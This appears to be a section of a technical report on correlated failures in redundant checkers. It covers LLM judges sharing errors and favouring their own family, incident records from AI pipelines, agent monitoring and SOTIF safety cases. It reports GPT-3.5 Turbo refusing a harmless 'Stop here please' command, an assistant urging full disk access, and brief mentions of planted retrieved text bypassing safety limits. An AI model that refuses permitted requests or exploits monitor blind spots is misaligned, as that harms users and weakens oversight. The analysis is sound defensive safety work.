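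### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Redundancy works well against hardware wear because physical wear can strike each part separately. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same does not follow for design faults in software. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, whose full journal version was published in 1986.

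Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more inputs and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

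The programs were individually reliable, failing on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected under independence.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several students tested whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, and forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. The specification did not cause this mistake. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

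The result drew years of criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of multi-version programming, and his former students. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the shared faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers answered that the students had tested their programs before the acceptance tests, and that the programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been published. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested whether failures were independent. In a NASA experiment with 20 programs, analysts who included one of the critics also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

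The reply is convincing on independence, but its figures also show that redundancy helped. A majority vote among three programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs, some 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often. An engineer who measured the voting system would therefore have had good reason to use it, but calculating its reliability from the separate failure rates would have greatly overstated it.

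### How often language models err together

Language models are not fully independent of one another, since developers often train them on overlapping data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

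This measure shows whether two wrong models would expose each other by disagreeing. It does not show how often both are wrong, which matters more when a checker only accepts or rejects. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes,

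n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is about 2.2 for the nine judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member. Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, and the rate would probably be lower for clear-cut mistakes.

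Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges by having each pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Five weaker open-weight judges had an average accuracy of 66%, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.20.

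Both studies of stronger models agree, but wrong answer keys could explain part of the pattern. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, which makes the judges' errors look correlated. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels barely changed the correlation, but they report this for their main bank of weaker judges. Strong judges make few real errors, so wrong labels account for a larger share of their measured errors. If 3% of the labels were wrong, two judges whose real errors were independent, each with a measured error rate of 8%, would show a correlation of about 0.3.

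### Does mixing families help?

Developers often choose a checker from a different company, hoping it will make different errors. Four studies report separate error correlations for pairs of models within and across families or providers: the two above, Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), and *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops.

| Study | Task | Same family | Different families |
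|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | Product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen | Mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Better of two responses, strong models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Mixing model families usually lowers the correlation between models' errors, but much of it remains, and the joint error rate may not fall much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to infer from each model's internal activations whether it accepted a claim. Two models from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another type of classifier, the rate was lower within families (8.4%) than across them (8.9%). The accuracy of the individual models affected the rate more than their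 family did.

For three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of errors, and each pair misses 1% together, as it would if their misses were independent. All three could still miss the same error anywhere between 0% and 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% under independence. Chen found that all 67 models in one test failed together on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, against 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. The 5.2% figure comes from only 17 problems, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

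### Judges and their own family's work

A checker may also be too lenient towards output that resembles its own. On medical questions, every judge in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges apparently favour answers like their own even without being told the source.

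In other studies, self-preference varied by judge. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found it in five of six judges and almost none in the sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge and a Llama judge favoured their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, but a Qwen judge marked its own family down by 2.8%.

The most relevant evidence for safety comes from *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark. Across 7,489 decisions, judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate. A checker from a different family is therefore a sensible default, though it may still miss errors because of knowledge gaps it shares with the model it checks.

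### Voting and debate at equal compute

Several models, or several copies of one model, can also answer the same question and then vote or debate. Much of the apparent benefit comes from using more computation. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested three-round debates between three agents, using 23 small models. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three of four tasks. But it showed no measurable gain over a majority vote of nine separate answers from the same model on three tasks, and scored 2.3 points lower on the fourth.

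*Think More or Read More?* (2026) similarly found that, across 980 settings with equal budgets, voting over one model's answers matched or beat debate in 93%, while debate was clearly ahead in 0.5%. Debating agents use part of their budget to read one another's messages. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that teams of identical models with 7 to 8 billion parameters used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as agents that corrected their own work alone, but were no more accurate. Agents in the teams often just adopted the majority's answer.

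Voting over several answers from one model is a strong baseline for accuracy because it averages out random errors, but it is a poor independent check because it leaves the model's consistent mistakes in place. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities, and the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models.

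A majority vote among different models can also be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but when models were wrong they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the majority often chose a shared wrong answer.

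### Diverse sensors and perception models in cars

Cars have one advantage over language models here, because their sensors can differ physically. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night, when cameras work less well. Rain or snow can still affect both. Engineers can list many of these conditions in advance, but it is much harder to list the inputs on which two language models will both fail.

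The differences between sensors may disappear once learned models interpret their signals. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) therefore proposes three or more redundant components, each with a different model type, training data and development team. Knight and Leveson's results are a reason to doubt that separate teams are enough. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that checks whether redundant subsystems are independent while the car is running and adjusts how they vote.

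Different kinds of sensors also need separate paths to the brakes. Uber's test car in Tempe had three kinds, but all their detections went through the same faulty prediction step. With Volvo's emergency braking switched off, the car had no other system that could brake when that step failed.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Choosing models for their differences has had little measured effect so far. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the 200 groups of models that were most diverse by its own measure with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the confidence intervals for the difference included zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an earlier finding that combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if their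 errors were independent. Models from different families differ in architecture and developer as well as training data, so comparing them cannot show what different training data would achieve alone.

Hossain and colleagues had more success in lowering the correlation. It was 0.07 when they paired strong judges with weak ones, compared with 0.44 among six strong judges. But the weak judges erred on 34% of pairs and the strong ones on 11%. Putting these averages into the formula above gives a joint error rate of 4.8% for a strong judge and a weak one, and 5.5% for two strong judges. The weak judge's extra errors cancel most of the benefit of the lower correlation, and it would also raise many more false alarms.

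A check that works in a different way is more promising, but it needs enough weight to change the decision. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven model judges with the result of a separate verification procedure. Accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points where the judges had split 4–3. Where at least five had agreed, the new vote changed no decisions because one vote cannot overturn such a majority. Shared blind spots often produce these large majorities, so a reliable check should be able to veto the result.

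*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends guarding learned components with simpler ones, some of which engineers can assure by conventional methods. For a refund agent, ordinary code could compare each payment with a fixed limit. Engineers can verify this code completely, and it still works if the language model misreads a customer's email. But the code and the agent can both fail if they use the same wrong customer record, and the code will approve an undeserved refund that is within the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard in a car often needs a learned model just to detect other vehicles. They base their argument on engineering principles and long practice with conventional systems. Where engineers can state the limit precisely, the argument for a simple guard is stronger than the argument for a second language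 model.

### Before a safety case multiplies two miss rates

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can estimate the rate of undetected errors with the chain rule that Bensalem and colleagues use, which multiplies the first model's error rate by the checker's miss rate on *those errors*, not on some other set. Suppose an agent errs in 5% of tasks, and its checker misses 5% of errors that testers planted but 30% of the agent's own. Undetected errors then occur in 1.5% of tasks, six times the 0.25% calculated from the planted errors.

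To justify the multiplication, engineers would need to measure several things:

- The checker's misses on the first model's real errors. Showing at 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% takes about 60 errors without a single miss. A model that errs once in 1,000 tasks would need about 60,000 tasks to produce them.
- The same figure in each group of conditions, because a mixture of easy and hard cases creates correlation by itself. In a car, they would also need to count runs of joint misses over time.
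- The rate at which all the checkers miss together, if there are more than two.
- The effect of shared inputs. If both models read the same outdated document, testing them on correct documents will not reveal the common-cause failure.

The correct answers must come from a source other than the models under test, and engineers should repeat the measurements when either model changes. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to choose among voting methods, but that is far too few to show that both models rarely miss the same error.

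Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test of whether two models' errors are independent, and it needs no labels. They give both models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. Counting such cases gives a minimum rate of shared error. This can be enough to show that the errors are not independent, but it cannot show that they are, because the count misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

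For very low failure rates, no feasible test is large enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability life-critical software needs, and that the subjective arguments for this assumption are too weak to replace experiments.

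## Incident records from deployed pipelines and agents

Incident records are a good place to look for interaction failures, because a product in daily use can handle far more requests than its developers could run as tests, and some of its failures will be ones they never thought to test for. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collects 150 incidents from systems with at least two interacting AI components. Of these, 97 come from the public issue trackers and post-mortems of 12 open-source projects, including LangChain and AutoGen, which developers use to build pipelines and agents. The other 53 are anonymised company reports from 2024 and 2025. Every incident had a documented cause and either affected users or alerted an on-call engineer.

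Paul and Nandy sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes in five categories, according to where each failure began.

| Category | Incidents | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 (25.3%) | A search index that no longer matches the model or the data (16) |
| Generation | 31 (20.7%) | Invented answers based on irrelevant documents (12) |
| Tools | 29 (19.3%) | A slow tool that holds up other components (10) |
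| Orchestration | 28 (18.7%) | Endless retries or loops (9) |
| Integration | 24 (16.0%) | Data that changes type between components (8) |

In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing output that passed every health check but was wrong. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In 34% of incidents, a failure in one component grew as it passed to others.

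The categories overlap more than the table shows. Paul and Nandy observe that generation failures often begin with poor retrieval, so some of the 31 generation incidents may belong under retrieval.

### The embedding-model incident

One company's pipeline answered questions from a collection of documents. It used an embedding model to turn each document into a vector (a list of numbers) and stored the results. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For each question, the pipeline computed a vector, retrieved the documents with the closest vectors, and passed them to a language model to write the answer. It measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

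A scheduled job then rebuilt the index with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, but the pipeline continued to encode questions with the old embedding model, text-embedding-ada-002. Two embedding models generally assign different directions to the same meaning, so comparing their vectors reveals little about the texts.

The average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the retriever returned a fixed number of documents however poorly they matched. The language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

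Both embedding models worked, the retriever returned the closest vectors, and the language model used the documents it received. The failure came from a mismatch between the index and the question encoder. This fits the general definition of an interaction failure, but it reverses the pattern in Zhang and colleagues' four-configuration test, where two updates are unsafe only when combined. Here the pipeline should work with both parts old or both new, and fails when only one of them changes. Updating one component at a time, normally a sensible precaution, would cause this failure.

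Language models can make such failures harder to notice by turning an error into a plausible story. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that Wu runs. In one, a malformed character cut short a request to a language model, and the server returned an error message. A logging function wrote this message to the channel that the next step read its data from. Another language model, which was meant to find themes across the user's notes, then wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" and sent it to the user, although there was no crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Every component had behaved as designed, and all the tests had passed. Sending log messages to a separate channel was enough to keep the error message out of the next step's data.

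### Injecting faults into a test pipeline

Paul and Nandy tested five remedies on a pipeline with six components: a query router, a retriever, a reranker that sorts the retrieved documents, a language model, a tool executor and an orchestrator. They designed one fault for each of the 23 failure modes, such as silently swapping the embedding model or slowing down a tool. They ran each scenario 100 times with and without each remedy.

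| Remedy | How it works | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | After 5 failures in 30 seconds, cuts off the component and sends a fallback response downstream | Failures reach 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 (89% fewer) | 30 seconds of fallback responses |
| Quality gate | Checks that retrieved documents are relevant and that the answer agrees with them | Catches 73% of silent failures | About 120 ms per request |
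| Component isolation | Gives each component its own memory, connections and usage limits | 28% of concurrent requests affected, down from 78% (64% fewer) | 18% more peak memory |
| Semantic validator | Checks that an output makes sense, for instance that a value is in a plausible range | Catches 81% of errors that pass format checks | 80 to 150 ms |
| Typed interface | Checks the type of all data passed between components | Prevents 92% of integration failures | 5 to 15 ms per boundary |

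Circuit breakers are an established remedy in conventional software, where they usually count error codes. Paul and Nandy argue that in AI systems they must also count low-quality outputs, because most AI failures return a success code.

A quality gate would have caught the embedding incident immediately. The gate in the experiment required an average similarity above 0.62, and the mismatched vectors averaged 0.41. But the right threshold depends on the embedding model, so a correct upgrade of both the index and the question encoder could also fail the gate. Engineers would have to recalibrate the threshold with every upgrade.

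Average recovery time after a failure was 8.4 minutes with three or more remedies and 28.7 minutes with basic monitoring alone. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that this baseline is weak, because many companies already retry failed requests after increasing delays. They did not test how much the remedies add to these retries.

The recovery times are also hard to reconcile with the incident records. If half of all failures take days to detect, the average recovery time with basic monitoring cannot be half an hour. Either the injected faults were much easier to notice than real ones, or the measured time excluded most of the time before detection. The 71% reduction therefore provides little evidence about silent failures, the more worrying half of all failures.

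All these figures come from a single testbed, and Paul and Nandy chose both the faults and the remedies. The margins of error, between 3 and 7 percentage points, may mostly reflect variation between repeated runs of the same 23 faults, and they give little indication of how well the remedies would handle unfamiliar faults. The paper also doesn't report false alarms, which makes its catch rates hard to interpret, because a gate that blocked every answer would catch 100% of silent failures. The experiment is reasonable evidence that each mechanism can work as intended, but its percentages may not hold for other systems.

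### A rounding error that could not have happened

One of the incidents cannot have happened as Paul and Nandy describe it. In their account, a program sent data from Python to a TypeScript tool and back, and rounding changed a confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001. They report that a strict equality test then failed and the system silently dropped 23% of its results.

Python and TypeScript normally store such numbers in standard double precision. Near 0.85, neighbouring double-precision numbers are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, but these two values differ by only 10⁻¹⁷. Both round to the same stored number,

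7656119366529843 / 2⁵³,

so the equality test would have succeeded. The Python documentation's *Floating Point Arithmetic* chapter gives a matching example, in which 0.1 and 0.10000000000000001 share one stored value.

The story may be based on a real incident. If one component had stored the threshold in single precision, it would have come back as about 0.85000002, and the test would have failed. Paul and Nandy also credit typed interfaces with preventing this incident, but that is doubtful. Both values are valid numbers of the expected type, so a check on type alone would accept either.

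In a second case, a pipeline ran for eleven days before anyone noticed that its F1 score, a measure of answer quality, had fallen from 0.82 to 0.59. Paul and Nandy attribute the drop to an index rebuild that changed how the vectors were normalised and so shifted their cosine similarities. But normalising a vector usually means rescaling it to length 1, which cannot change its cosine similarity to other vectors because that measure ignores length. The explanation could still hold if the database used a different measure of closeness, or if the rebuild changed more than the vectors' length.

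These problems suggest that Paul and Nandy took some of the reported causes at face value. They do not cast doubt on the existence of silent failures, which Wu documents in much more detail. Outsiders cannot check the company incidents, which are anonymous and come from a few organisations.

### Do people agree on what kind of failure it was?

Two researchers sorted the 150 incidents independently and reached a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But they had already gone through two rounds of reconciling their differences, so the score does not measure how well two people would agree without discussion.

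Discussion can greatly improve agreement between labellers. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026), two people decided which software projects counted as agentic AI. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.32 in the first round and rose to 0.83 after they discussed their disagreements, refined the criteria and labelled the projects again.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known classification of agent failures. It derived 14 failure modes from over 1,600 traces, or records of runs, from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Annotators reached a kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.88, but only after rounds of discussion and on just 15 traces. On systems that had played no part in developing the categories, kappa was 0.79, which is still good. But a language model assigned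 most of the labels in the full dataset.

Agreement is lower when measured on initial labels. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems. Kappa was 0.57 for the exact set of categories and 0.37 for the hardest single category. The annotators agreed more on where the failure occurred, with all three choosing the same step in 74% of cases. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) reports an even larger contrast for reasoning errors in single models. Native speakers and an automated inspector agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was wrong (0.93), but hardly at all on whether the error was of one particular kind (0.09).

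Small differences in incident counts between failure modes therefore mean little. Several of Paul and Nandy's modes contain only six incidents each, so relabelling two or three incidents would noticeably change the ranking. The broad finding that many failures are silent is more robust, because it depends less on the exact category given to each incident.

### Where the classifications agree and differ

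Shah and colleagues studied 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects on GitHub. The most common root cause was a mismatch between the data one component produced and the form another expected (28%), followed by changes in outside software the project depended on (22%). Both causes resemble Paul and Nandy's integration failures and stale indexes, so in both studies many failures began where components that change separately interact.

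The studies also agree that errors often stay hidden. Shah and colleagues counted 47 faults in the code for detecting and handling failures, and some of these faults suppressed the error. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without any error signal.

Many of the differences are due to how researchers collected their cases.

| Study | Source of cases | What the source tends to miss |
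|---|---|---|
| Paul and Nandy | Incidents with a documented cause and visible effects | Failures that nobody noticed or explained |
| Cemri and colleagues | Multi-agent systems working on benchmark tasks | Installation problems and slow decline over weeks |
| Shah and colleagues | Bugs that developers reported and fixed | Wrong answers with no obvious fault in the code |
| Wu | Silent incidents in one live assistant | Crashes and failures that are still silent |

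In Shah and colleagues' sample, 155 faults were in infrastructure, such as incompatible software versions, and only 6 were in the coordination of parallel operations. (Their published counts add up to 370 faults, not 385.) Benchmark traces contain few installation problems because an agent has to be running to produce a trace. So Cemri and colleagues found a different mixture, with misalignment between agents as one of their three main categories.

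Coordination failures may still be common outside benchmarks. Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 developers, 84% of whom thought the classification broadly covered the faults they had encountered. But several reported coordination failures that it didn't include, such as agents misreading one another's messages. One developer called coordination the biggest problem in multi-agent systems, and another pointed to outputs that look correct but are logically wrong. Developers may rarely file such failures as bugs because there is no single line of code to fix.

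A system's design also determines which categories of failure can occur. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers teams in which each agent keeps a private context instead of sharing a workspace. Three of Cemri and colleagues' failure modes do not arise in such teams, including the loss of a shared conversation history. New ones appear, such as an agent never discovering that another has the capability it needs.

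Some supposed failure modes may not cause failure. Cemri and colleagues list needless repetition of steps as a failure mode. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied their categories to another agent and, with Gemini 3 Flash, found repeated steps in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones. Incorrect verification was much more strongly associated with failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. A collection of incidents contains no successful runs, so researchers cannot make this comparison from incident records alone.

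### Using FMEA to sort alarms

Monitoring a deployed agent can produce thousands of alarms, so engineers need to know which to investigate first. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) adapted failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to set these priorities. They use four severity levels from a US military safety standard: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. People investigate findings at the top two levels, and software tracks the rest. The full method also considers how likely a failure is and how widely its effects spread, but the experiment used only severity.

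They tested it on an agent that audits a fictional manufacturer's invoices, bank statements and other documents. They prepared 120 bundles, planted one error in each of 100, and ran the agent 220 times on bundles with and without errors.

The agent had two known defects in how its components fitted together. It identified each document's type but did not pass the type on, so the next component treated every document as an invoice. Another component was supposed to compare documents but received none. The agent produced no useful findings about the planted errors, and the monitors' alarms looked the same whether or not a bundle contained an error.

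The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The system rated 243 of them as critical and sent those for human review. Of these, 220 arose because the simulator wrongly counted hidden files as missing documents, and the other 23 were about the agent itself.

The other 10,210 findings went to automatic tracking. Of these, 10,057 came from the monitor that had detected the agent treating every document as an invoice. This defect helped hide all 100 planted errors, yet the system rated all of these findings as marginal, so the procedure would not have sent any of them to a person. Boston and colleagues had given each monitor a suggested severity in advance. An ordinary FMEA traces a defect's effects up to the whole system, which might have given this one a higher rating.

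Boston and colleagues make a good case for monitoring the connections between components before looking for subtle errors in individual tasks. Their experiment does not show that the triage sends the right failures to people. Their version of FMEA also leaves out the traditional rating of how easily someone would detect the failure. Paul and Nandy's detection times suggest that this rating may be especially important for compound AI systems.

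### Which failures endanger someone?

Most of these records do not separate dangerous failures from those that only lower quality. Paul and Nandy report no severity ratings. Three of their failure modes are clearly relevant to safety or security: text planted in retrieved documents to mislead the model, manipulated context that bypasses safety limits, and tools that give an agent more permissions than it should have. Each accounts for 6 incidents, and together they make up 12% of the total. Incidents that involve a deliberate attack fall outside SOTIF.

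Many other incidents affected cost or quality. In one, an agent retried a failing step all weekend and ran up a bill of $2,400. But how dangerous a type of failure is depends on what the system is used for. Nine days of answers from irrelevant documents would be a nuisance in a recipe search, but could kill someone if doctors used the system to check drug doses.

The use of the system therefore has to be part of the rating. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, propose four tiers:

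- *Critical*: irreversible harm, for example in healthcare or power supply
- *High*: serious but recoverable harm, for example in managing financial accounts
- *Moderate*: limited consequences, for example in scheduling
- *Low*: errors that people can easily check, for example in drafts that someone reviews

They also rate individual failures by how far the harm could spread, whether people can reverse it, how much autonomy the agent has, and whether anyone would notice in time. They base these ratings on their own judgement, without data on actual harm.

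Two of Wu's incidents, both from the same system, show the difference between a loss of quality and a safety risk. In one, the assistant saved notes in a file that the surrounding software reserved for its own signals. For the next 13 hours, the software removed the text of every reply, so the user received nothing. This was a serious loss of quality, but unlikely to hurt anyone who could use another tool. In the other, the user asked an unrelated question after a system alert had entered the chat history, and the assistant told the user to give a scheduling program access to the entire disk. Following this baseless advice could have weakened the computer's security.

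Silence can itself make a failure more dangerous because it lowers controllability: nobody can intervene in a failure they have not noticed.

### Rates and unnoticed failures

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a type of failure occurs outside the laboratory. Estimating how often it occurs also requires a count of uses, which Paul and Nandy do not give. Their 150 incidents could have come from a million requests or a billion. Each component's share of the incidents is also hard to interpret. Retrieval accounts for a quarter of them, but this may be because most of the systems used retrieval, not because it is unusually unreliable.

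Researchers can calculate a failure rate if they examine every run in a fixed set. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) did this for seven agent frameworks and found 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs, or 16.5%. But these were benchmark tasks focused on security, so the rate in ordinary use could be very different.

Incident records also leave out failures that nobody noticed. The 4.2-day average covers only silent failures that someone eventually detected, and Wu acknowledges the same limitation. People found about 70% of Wu's incidents by reading the assistant's output, although the system had 4,286 automated tests. A company whose staff never read the output could record fewer incidents even if its product were less safe.

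Rare types of failure are easy to miss in a sample of incidents. If a failure mode accounts for 1% of all incidents, the chance that a random sample of 150 contains none is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured how many types were found in samples of different sizes, using 3,211 failed runs with 26 detailed types of failure. Samples of 50 runs contained 81% of the types on average, samples of 500 contained 95%, and even samples of 2,000 did not always contain them all.

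Records are more useful for preventing repeats. Wu compared 15 of the incidents with the automated checks that existed before each one. None of the checks would have fully caught the incident, usually because nobody had thought of that kind of failure. The checks added afterwards covered at least half of the relevant failure class in 13 of the 15 cases. This is Wu's own assessment of a system Wu designed, but it makes sense that a known failure is easier to check for than an unknown one.

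Companies could fill part of the gap by checking a random sample of outputs, including those that raised no alarm. If reviewers checked about 300 independent answers and found no serious errors, the company could be 95% confident that the serious error rate was below 1%, provided the reviewers hadn't missed any. In the embedding incident, reading even a few random answers each day might have exposed the problem well before the ninth day.

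## Applying SOTIF to a pipeline of foundation models

To judge whether SOTIF could prevent incidents, engineers have to apply it to a pipeline of foundation models (large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks) before release. Few people have published an attempt to do this, and the closest one involves a car.

### Voice commands for a car

Talk2Drive is an open-source program for controlling a car by voice. The speech model Whisper transcribes what the driver says, a language model interprets the transcript, and the program runs the matching vehicle command. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety argument for this pipeline around one hazardous event, delayed steering. The paper considers two causes: a slow response, which it places under ISO 21448, and a model that does not act as people intend, which it places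 under ISO/PAS 8800.

They then spoke 30 commands to the program with each of four language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest, averaging 1.8 seconds from speech to command. A car at a motorway speed of 30 m/s travels about 55 metres in that time. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the language-model step alone took 17.5 seconds on average and 103 seconds at worst. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help when the driver said "Stop here please".

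One error arose between two models. The driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane", but in the run with Claude Opus 4.5, Whisper returned an empty transcript, and the pipeline still chose to change lanes to the left. An empty transcript would be harmless if the next step asked the driver to repeat the command.

Feakins and colleagues present the 30 commands as evidence that such failures exist, not of how often they happen. They also had no reliable way to mark the answers. The models' choices agreed with a keyword rule 57% to 70% of the time, but the rule itself responds to "Please speed up" with a lane change to the left. They conclude that their safety argument is incomplete. *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (2026) identifies a related gap in the automotive standards, which acknowledge performance limits but do not specify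 how engineers should expose and audit ambiguous interpretations.

### An invented medication service

No published example seems to apply all the SOTIF activities to a pipeline of foundation models outside a car. The example below is invented, including its medicines and numbers.

A hospital answers about 400 written questions a day from patients on their medicines. A retrieval model finds passages in approved leaflets, a drafting model writes a reply from those passages, and a checking model compares the reply with the passages. If the checking model accepts the reply, the service sends it at once. Otherwise the question goes to a pharmacist.

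The hospital starts, as a carmaker would, by stating the operational design domain.

| | The service answers | A pharmacist answers |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Adults asking about their own prescriptions | Children, pregnant patients, anyone asking for someone else |
| Medicine | 200 listed medicines | All others |
| Question | When and how to take a medicine, missed doses, storage | Changing a dose, new symptoms, a suspected overdose |
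| Form | Written English | Other languages, photographs |

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using operational design domains for AI systems in general. Khlaaf's version covers the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors look for hazards by working through combinations of these. Bensalem and colleagues add an "autonomy envelope" for agents, which sets the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and how long the agent may run before a checkpoint. The medication service has a small envelope because it may send only one reply and cannot change a prescription.

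Defining the service's domain is no harder than defining a car's, but it is harder to tell when a case falls outside it. A car can check its position against a map to tell whether it is on a motorway. The service can look up a patient's age and prescriptions, but it may have to infer a pregnancy from a passing remark, and the patient may not mention it at all.

The hospital therefore needs a detector for questions outside the domain. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, warns that a detector based on machine learning will also make errors. Suppose 1% of questions fall outside the domain and the detector misses 5% of them. The service then answers an out-of-domain question once in every 2,000 questions, or about once every five days.

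Inputs are also open-ended within the domain, as they are on roads. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can list every driving situation and instead calls for test cases that cover all the essential scenarios in the design. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the domain from data. The hospital could try this with past questions to its pharmacists, but patients may ask a machine things they would not ask a person.

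### Rating one hazard

The hazard in this example is that a patient receives instructions to take an unsafely high dose of a medicine. The hospital rates this hazard as an automotive engineer would rate a vehicle hazard.

*Severity* is in the highest class, S3, because some overdoses are fatal. Czarnecki and Kuwajima could tie each class for cars to a range of impact speeds, but that reasoning does not carry over, because the harm from an extra tablet depends on the medicine and on the patient's weight, kidney function and other prescriptions. The harm may also appear days later, when nobody connects it with the reply.

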